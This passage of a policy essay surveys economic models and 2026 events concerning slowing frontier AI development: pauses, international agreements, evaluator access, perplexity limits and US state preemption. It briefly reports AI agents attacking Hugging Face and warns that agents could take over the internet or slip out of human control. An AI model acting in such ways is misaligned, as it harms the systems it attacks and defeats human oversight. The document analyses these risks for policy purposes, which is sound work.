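| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2 or more. With γ at 2, unlimited consumption would raise an average American's welfare by only about a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that. Longer lives, however, don't lose value as people get richer. If AI halved the death rate, people should accept a risk of more than 25 percent even when γ is 3. Medical advances therefore give techno-optimists a much better argument for a large gamble than economic growth does.

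One of Jones's results seems to conflict with *Astronomical Waste*. When he gave more weight to the future and assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90 percent, because all later generations would also live longer. But in his model, people have only one chance to adopt AI. If they could wait and get the same benefits later at a lower risk, later generations would lose almost nothing and would be more likely to exist. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. He also says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent as illustrations.

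*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include growth that would happen without AI and the option of a pause to improve safety. Growth from other sources weakens the case for a gamble, since people who refuse it still become richer. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code had hidden some of the best pauses. After the correction, pausing became the best choice in cases where it hadn't been before. A small mistake can therefore reverse the conclusions of these models.

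### Buying safety with money

Society can also make AI safer by spending money on safety instead of delaying development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that developers will go ahead and asks how much society should spend on reducing the danger. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's economic output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it threatened. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head.

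How much it makes sense to spend on safety depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's central case, AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national output on it would remove a quarter. Even so, he found that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent. When he varied the assumptions at random, the best level averaged above 8 percent, although it was zero in some cases where the risk was low and the research was ineffective.

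These results count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, take the same approach to catastrophes in general, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more prevention than governments fund. They add that arguments from the distant future are unsuitable for a democracy because they would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much to spend, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now." Even 1 percent of American output would be about $300 billion a year.

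Techno-optimists could accept this conclusion without accepting any delay. But it is unclear whether safety research could use so much money effectively. The field has few experienced researchers, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time. If ten times the money produces only twice the progress, money can replace some of the delay but not all of it.

### Can going faster be safer?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) challenge the assumption that slower progress is safer. They distinguish between risks that build up over time and risks that come with each advance. A world with dangerous weapons and poor defenses faces the first kind for as long as it stays that way. If the danger is 1 percent a year and good defenses take 20 years to develop, the total risk is about 18 percent. If faster progress cuts the wait to 10 years, the total is less than 10 percent. Reaching an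 advance sooner doesn't reduce the second kind of risk, such as the danger of switching on a new system for the first time.

They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, because these societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Risk may therefore rise as technology advances and then fall, in which case faster growth would shorten the dangerous period. This is one of the best arguments for techno-optimism, because it accepts that extinction is possible. But it works only if the danger comes mainly from time spent at a given level of technology, and if governments respond sensibly as the danger grows. Advocates of caution about AI worry most about the step to superintelligence itself, and they doubt that governments will respond in time.

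Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, it is usually best to adopt a new technology slowly at first and then faster as evidence of its safety builds up, because society doesn't know at first whether the technology will do great harm, learns more over time, and can't fully undo the harm. Suppose a technology would bring $10 billion a year if safe but has a 10 percent chance of causing $200 billion of permanent damage. If a year's trial in one small industry would reveal whether it is safe, delaying wider adoption for that year costs an average of $9 billion in lost benefits and prevents an average of $20 billion in damage.

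Their most surprising result is that society should sometimes adopt a more productive technology more slowly, if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's power. An optimist who says AI will transform the economy may therefore be giving a reason to introduce it gradually. However, their model is about misuse in particular industries, where a government can delay adoption in banks while allowing it in shops. It applies less well to a single system that could endanger everyone from inside a laboratory.

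Planning is harder when regulators don't know what they will learn about a technology's dangers, or when. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) found that the rule that does best in the worst case, however that information arrives, is a speed limit that adapts over time. Like Bostrom's model of testing, this result favors a rule that responds to evidence over a pause of fixed length. But a rule chosen for the worst case may be unnecessarily slow if evidence arrives quickly.

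### Promising both safety and speed

Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator can promise the public both a monthly limit on the risk of catastrophe and a limit on how late each advance in AI arrives. He defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI. He models one AI laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and researching safety.

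The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI. It supposes that a laboratory working at full speed would need 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work. It puts the chance of catastrophe during those months at 75 percent. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows a year of delay, for a total of 30 months.

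Without any safety research, the most advanced model at the end of that period would be about 57 times more dangerous than the limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all the laboratory's computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. This fits into 30 months, but if safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

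Gan's main proposal is that the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, it can do the same development work with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even if that research is only 69 percent as productive as he expects, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have received.

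The 13 percent figure makes the plan look easier than it would be. Customers would receive nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because Gan expects AI services to be worth far more later, after the laboratory returns to normal. No company could easily survive 30 months without revenue, so the plan would need public money or an agreement between companies. If regulators could be sure that safety research was as productive as Gan expects, a shorter delay would be enough. The laboratory would spend seven and a half months on safety alone, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. The remaining risk would again be 8 percent.

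All these figures rest on judgment, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Gan started from another estimate by the AI Futures Project, that a strict system of outside safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause, and calculated that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. His results therefore depend on the AI Futures Project's estimates and aren't independent evidence for them. Other forecasters give much lower risks, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

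His formula for the value of a month's pause is useful whatever the numbers:

value of a month = (share of later risk that a month of research removes × risk still ahead) − risk of waiting a month with the current model.

A pause is worth a great deal early in development, when the current model is fairly safe and most of the risk lies ahead. It is worth less near the end, when the current model is dangerous and less risk is left to remove. With the laboratory's usual amount of safety research, a pause that begins after about month 16 of the 18 does more harm than good.

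In Gan's basic model, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is at the start, which contradicts Bostrom's advice to hurry now and pause later. The disagreement is about how safety research works. The model assumes that this research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons still apply to later, more capable AI. When Gan instead assumed that its productivity triples as AI improves and that half of the early lessons become useless, the best time to begin the pause moved to just after month 9. But pausing then reduced the risk by only 3 percentage points more than pausing at the start, so starting too early added much less risk than not pausing.

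Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning also holds in the model. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by limiting the computing power used for it raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous AI models are in use for longer.

### The numbers that divide the two camps

A delay could also become permanent, so the calculation has to include the risk of stagnation. Bostrom worries that officials who are always free to postpone a launch will keep deciding "not today." On his assumptions, a permanent ban would deprive an average person of 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life, almost as many as death would. If a pause had a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly 5 percentage points just to offset that chance. People who expect AI to add only a few years to their lives would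 estimate a much smaller loss.

Leaving permanence aside, the opening arithmetic implies that a year's delay must remove at least 0.76 percentage points of extinction risk to be worthwhile, if AI would otherwise prevent every death. Whether it can depends on how much risk there is to begin with and what share of it a year of safety work removes, which is why the two camps find each other's conclusions so strange.

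| Share of the risk that a year's delay removes | Starting risk above which the delay saves lives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 10% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5 percent should reject the delay even if it would make AI perfectly safe. At the survey median of 5 percent, the delay is worth supporting if it would remove about 15 percent of that risk, and at 50 percent it needs to remove only 1.5 percent. These thresholds are lower if AI would take years to reduce deaths, and tiny for anyone who gives much weight to future generations.

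Experiments, unlike further argument about values, might settle how much safety a month of delay provides. Repeating tests like Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos 5 with two newer models could show how quickly safety work progresses. But the newer models differed in other ways too, and the test covered only one type of misbehavior. Researchers would also need to know whether a lower rate of misbehavior in such tests means a lower chance of catastrophe, and whether the improvement holds when the next model is more capable.

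## What would slowing frontier AI do to competition and the balance of power?

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. The first signatories included Amodei and Clark, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

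Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories wanted help building the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown. Reece (2026) quotes their phrase for this, "the option to buy time." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that his company had helped with the wording. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories thought no company could risk slowing down alone.

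Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

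1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the pause letter appeared, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. His position resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry at first and slow down near the end.

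Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give up much of the benefit of new models and leave much of the danger, since the incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests.

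Other critics think pacing is too weak, and the AI researcher David Krueger has demanded a moratorium. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a moratorium in November as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to separate the two objections by saying whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. If so, he and Krueger disagree mainly about diplomacy; otherwise, they disagree about whether anyone can build frontier AI systems safely.

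### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection is that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States. Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* argued that Chinese dominance was the greatest risk from AI and that Americans should respond by developing AI as fast as they could. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in November 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" and that the United States had to win by racing ahead. Nvidia profits from the race by selling chips to the companies in it, but Huang could still be right about the size of the gap.

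Amodei accepts much of this objection, since he also wants to prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express describes his answer, which is to slow China at the same time. He would restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect American models from theft, and stop unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei admits and could allow a longer delay.

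These measures make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* calling the plan an attempt to hold back China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies." A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should agree to slow down while the United States denies it chips. Amodei could reply that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and that the two governments don't need to trust each other if they can check each other's conduct. IFP, a think tank that favors faster technological progress, wants the US government to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants Congress to ensure companies can build data centers in America, so it evidently sees no conflict between expanding AI and preparing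 to slow it.

### How long could a pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) tried to calculate how much time a leading country has. In his model, a follower six months behind the leader advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up knowledge from the leader, which he calls diffusion. If the leader stops, diffusion slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn.

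As a simplified example, suppose the leader is 100 points ahead when it stops. The follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and also closes the remaining gap at a rate of about 13 percent a month. At first it gains nearly 17 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. But its gains shrink as the gap narrows, so after six months it is still about 31 points behind, and it needs about 12 months in total to catch up. A lead that equals six months of progress at the follower's initial pace therefore lasts about a year.

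Gan then compared the chance of a catastrophe if only the leading country pauses with the chance if both countries pause. Safety research continues during every pause.

| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

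For the first year, a joint pause is hardly safer than a pause by the leader alone, but it can continue after that without the follower overtaking the leader.

These results depend on Gan's assumption that the danger ends for everyone when one country builds AI that outperforms top experts in every field, perhaps because that country then uses the AI to protect the rest. If each country's program instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, a 24-month joint pause loses almost all of its benefit, and the chance of catastrophe after it is 79 percent.

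A joint pause also gives each country a reason to cheat. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody discovers in time is worth 3.2. A country that inspectors catch in time ends up in the race. If *p* is the chance that they catch it, cheating doesn't pay when

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *p* must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors could therefore deter cheating even if they usually missed it. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is a poor guarantee if one success could be disastrous.

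Cheating gets harder to deter as the pause continues. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months even while it follows the agreement, so a country that starts cheating later needs less time to catch up. Inspectors then have less time to find the secret program and must search more intensively.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after paying for inspections |
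|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Once the value in the last column falls below 1.0, just before month 19, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if they cost twice as much, it can't begin. The countries can also extend the agreement to about 25 months by committing to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable.

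An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are closer in AI capability. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the assumed cost of inspections. So if Huang is right about how close China is, a slowdown is riskier for the United States and a treaty is harder to keep. A race would still be unsafe, and in Gan's example both countries would still prefer a reliable agreement.

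The precise dates deserve little confidence. The six-month lead, the year needed to catch up and the risk of an unrestrained race are the AI Futures Project's judgments, which Gan also used in his paper on risk ceilings. He chose the values of cooperating, cheating and racing himself, and he says that no evidence guides the two main quantities behind them. When he used the risks from his simulations instead of the milder ones in his example, the agreement could work only between about months 6 and 10. When he also lowered the assumed chance of catastrophe from unrestrained development from 75 percent to 25 percent, the agreement could work for only about three days. His general point is more secure, because a growing stock of chips shortens the warning time even when neither country's models improve.

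The model supports the China objection against some kinds of slowdown. Gan tested a limit on monthly risk and a rule that researchers must use an older model to develop new ones. Both made the leader's own program safer. But when only the leader adopted them, the chance of catastrophe worldwide rose from 80 percent to 97 percent with the risk limit and 87 percent with the older-model rule. Both policies slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets the follower catch up. The chance of catastrophe was 41 percent when the leader instead devoted 5 percent of its computing power to improving its models and 25 percent to safety throughout.

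Better security also gives the leader more time. Halving the rate at which knowledge leaks to the follower adds about three months to the time the follower needs, more than twice as much as halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. Companies that protect their models from theft therefore reduce the loss of national power from a later slowdown. This applies only to knowledge companies can protect, and researchers also spread ideas by publishing and changing jobs.

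### Would a slowdown protect the largest companies?

Many techno-optimists suspect that companies asking for a slowdown want to protect themselves from competitors. At a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Y Combinator, the startup investor run by Garry Tan, raised a similar concern in 2024 when it organized young companies against a California bill on the safety of large AI models.

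The suspicion extends beyond techno-optimists. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but objects to the winner of that race setting the pace for everyone. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had described a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, even if Amodei is sincere. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, so he also asked for laws.

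Whether a slowdown helps the leading companies depends on its design. If every company has to develop at half its previous speed, today's ranking lasts longer and the leaders benefit. If companies agree on a maximum level of capability, those behind can keep improving until they reach it, and the leaders lose their technical lead. Suppose the leader would reach the limit in three months and a rival in nine. If the limit stays in place for a year, both would have equally capable models by the end, though the leader would still have more customers and money.

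A private agreement to slow AI development could also harm competition. Companies that jointly limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, because they can then raise prices without losing customers to one another. Amodei admits that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Officials could approve limits on dangerous capabilities while leaving companies free to compete on price and service, but they would have to understand the technology well enough to tell whether a limit improves safety or mainly protects the companies from competition.

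Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run or modify it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and that closing American models would hurt the United States more than China. In July 2026, shortly before the employees' letter, several AI companies signed another letter defending open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic hadn't signed. The company replied that it had never advocated a ban on such models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

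A limit on frontier capability would not affect existing open models and would allow new ones below the limit. But developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they publish it, so regulators would have to apply the limit before release and be fairly sure of their measurements. Small developers that train their models on the outputs of larger ones would also lose something if governments stopped this practice, known as distillation. The objection and the reply are both partly right, since the measures that would slow China also make it harder for small firms to catch up.

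### Would unused chips make the next surge faster?

Companies keep buying chips during a pause, and critics fear the companies will use the larger stock to advance even faster when the pause ends. Altman made this argument in 2023, when he wrote that developing AI sooner would lead to a more gradual transition because there would be less spare computing power to exploit.

Under Gan's assumptions, a laboratory that stopped for 12 months at the start of his 18-month scenario would delay the final system by only about five months. Its computing power would quadruple during the pause, which would double the speed of its research. After resuming work at full speed, it would need only about 11 months to finish, so the system would arrive after about 23 months instead of 18.

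Advocates of caution should take the risk of a fast advance after a pause seriously, because it would give researchers less time at each level of capability. But such an advance also weakens the claim that a pause would cause stagnation, because the laboratory recovers more than half of the lost time. Critics can't consistently argue both that progress will surge after a pause and that it won't recover.

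The surge isn't inevitable. During the pause, a laboratory can use its chips to serve customers and study safety, and regulators can limit its speed afterwards. Gan's earlier plan for a 12-month pause, for example, rules out a surge. A company would follow such a plan only if somebody enforced it, because the more chips the company had, the more it could gain by abandoning the plan.

### Later benefits, and an argument for pacing from the other side

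A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own forecast a delay of a year or two would lead to many more deaths from disease. His case for pacing depends on the delay making AI considerably safer.

A short delay would save lives on balance even if it reduced the risk of extinction only slightly. If AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a six-week delay would need to cut that risk by about 0.09 percentage points. People would also keep existing models, which doctors and scientists have hardly begun to use fully.

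In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues for slowing down on techno-optimist grounds. His slogan, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," adapts a military saying about soldiers who act quickly because they avoid fumbling. Nuclear power and gene therapy offer some support for the idea, since accidents contributed to long stoppages in both. Similarly, OpenAI lost training time because of the Hugging Face break-in, and better safeguards might have prevented that loss.

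This argument supports precautions that prevent long interruptions, but not a slowdown that takes more time than it is likely to save. A techno-optimist who accepts it should want to know how likely a serious accident is, as advocates of caution do.

### How would anyone know that a company had slowed down?

Amodei's first step is meant to make it possible to check promises. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's employees can publish assessments without prior approval, although Anthropic may remove some kinds of confidential information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access levels, and some evaluators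 at the lowest level still need permission to publish.

Six evaluators may not be enough. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant, who points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Zvi thinks the companies haven't delivered everything that "employee-like access" implies, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. For example, Anthropic removed information from METR's October report. But six evaluators could still check something simple, such as whether a large training run has started.

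Developers would also need a common measure to set a common limit, and OpenAI proposed one on November 22. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had called for voluntary slowdowns in September, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). He suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Under the plan described in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would promise not to pass an agreed level until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behavior.

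OpenAI published the logarithm of its models' perplexity on its own computer code, where lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to solve open mathematical problems when it moved to a model at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, GPT-4 40 percent and the newer model 47 percent. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent. He doesn't know what those abilities will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

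Perplexity misses many gains in capability because it describes a model after pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Later training and longer reasoning can make the model much more capable without changing the score. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although almost three years separated them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

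A limit on perplexity has one advantage over a limit on computing power, which many earlier proposals used. Companies are learning to get better results from the same number of chips, so a computing limit becomes weaker each year, while a perplexity limit keeps the same cap on how well a model can predict text. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. When he published the plan, no other developer had publicly agreed to it.

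### What the pauses of 2026 did

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work, which provides a small test of what a slowdown does. Details of the earlier pauses come from the companies' own posts and the Associated Press.

| Company | When | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summer (announced August 31) | Outside cybersecurity tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
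| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until August 28 |
| OpenAI | Late September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI also abandoned the release of a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model in September, after it did worse in safety tests.

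Progress continued at about its previous rate. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 on its capabilities index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, up from an earlier trend of 14 or 15. By late November, OpenAI had GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model. Its revenue also seems to have grown. News reports put its annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August and near $70 billion at the end of September, although the second figure came from unnamed sources.

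Techno-optimists should have expected this from pauses so short. Two weeks of progress at Epoch's rate is about 0.6 points, and Epoch's score for one older model differs by 0.4 points between editions of its data. OpenAI released Astra only days after its August pause ended, so most of the work behind it came earlier. Revenue mainly reflects models that customers can already use. The companies also continued many other projects, and nobody can observe how fast the companies would have advanced without the pauses.

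Anthropic's latest delay is a somewhat better test because it postpones the start of a new generation of models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that he wanted more time to improve alignment and protect the company's models from theft. In Gan's model, better protection would also slow foreign rivals. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to help develop later ones. This wait is a very short version of the rule that backfired in Gan's model when only the leader followed it.

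The six-week delay is evidence against the view that no company will ever slow down alone, though it is much shorter than the year a leader could wait in Gan's model. It doesn't test the stagnation argument. If caution were causing a lasting slowdown, the gaps between model generations would keep growing, and by December 2026 neither company had held back a generation for a year.

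## How have the two arguments shaped law and government policy?

Companies can slow down by choice, as Anthropic did in November 2026, but only governments can make every company do so. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has mostly argued against using that power, and the European Union has postponed some rules it had already passed. American states have kept passing laws, but much narrower ones than advocates of caution first wanted.

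### The Trump administration's case for speed

Vice President JD Vance presented the stagnation argument as American policy at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and asked Europeans to approach AI with optimism. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlighted his remark that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety."

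Vance said that restricting AI would protect established companies, and that complying with the EU's privacy law was so expensive that some small firms had blocked European users. Studies of that law partly support him, although the largest estimates of its effect are probably too high. He also credited America's lead in AI to its "open regulatory environment." This claim is harder to show, because Britain also has few rules specific to AI and attracts only a small fraction of the investment that America does.

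The speech pleased people who had made the same case for years. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by Thierer's current think tank, the R Street Institute, praised Vance for choosing permissionless innovation over the precautionary principle. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the move away from treating AI as mainly a safety issue.

In July the administration turned these ideas into a program, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which described AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage." The plan, signed by David Sacks and two others, told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain funds. It accepted, however, that states could pass "prudent" AI laws.

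The plan was less one-sided than its language suggested, since it included research on understanding and controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks. Its signatories also thought hospitals and other large organizations were adopting AI slowly, partly because people distrusted it and lacked clear standards for managing its risks. If so, some rules could speed up adoption, much as safety rules helped persuade people to fly.

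### Overriding the states

The administration's allies in Congress wanted preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. A clause in the 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its supporters argued that companies couldn't innovate under 50 different sets of rules. Opponents in both parties objected that it would cancel protections for children and artists before Congress had written any of its own.

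Construction Dive reported that Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to advance a compromise. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The vote defeated preemption, but it was not a vote for slower AI, since many of the laws at stake dealt with issues like faked images and children's safety.

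Republican lawmakers tried again that November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). When Congress still didn't act, Trump signed an executive order on December 11. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he wanted to protect innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime." He told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving part of the money in a federal broadband program.

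The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Its chief economist counted 131 AI laws that states enacted in 2025. He expected about $561 billion of the savings to come from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster. More than 90 percent of the estimate depends on the assumption that state laws slow adoption considerably, which is the claim in dispute.

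A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each stage. By late November 2026, the administration was still relying on an executive order, a proposed framework for Congress and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute.

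The pressure may still have led Colorado to weaken the broad AI law it passed in 2024. The Justice Department and xAI challenged the law in court, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complained that it dropped important safety and testing requirements. But Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so Colorado might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

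Congress is now considering a trade between the two camps. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the FRONTIER Act, a draft bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, states could not impose their own requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

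After the November election, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules, which would give the industry much less of what it wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and Trahan might proceed without him.

Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a December 1 panel where CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, worried that conflicting rules would lead small companies to withdraw from some states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to blocking state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Techno-optimists often say that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to regulate it well, and Fiefia's point is that a federal ban on new state rules would go out of date just as quickly.

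### From "no brakes" to the White House Accord

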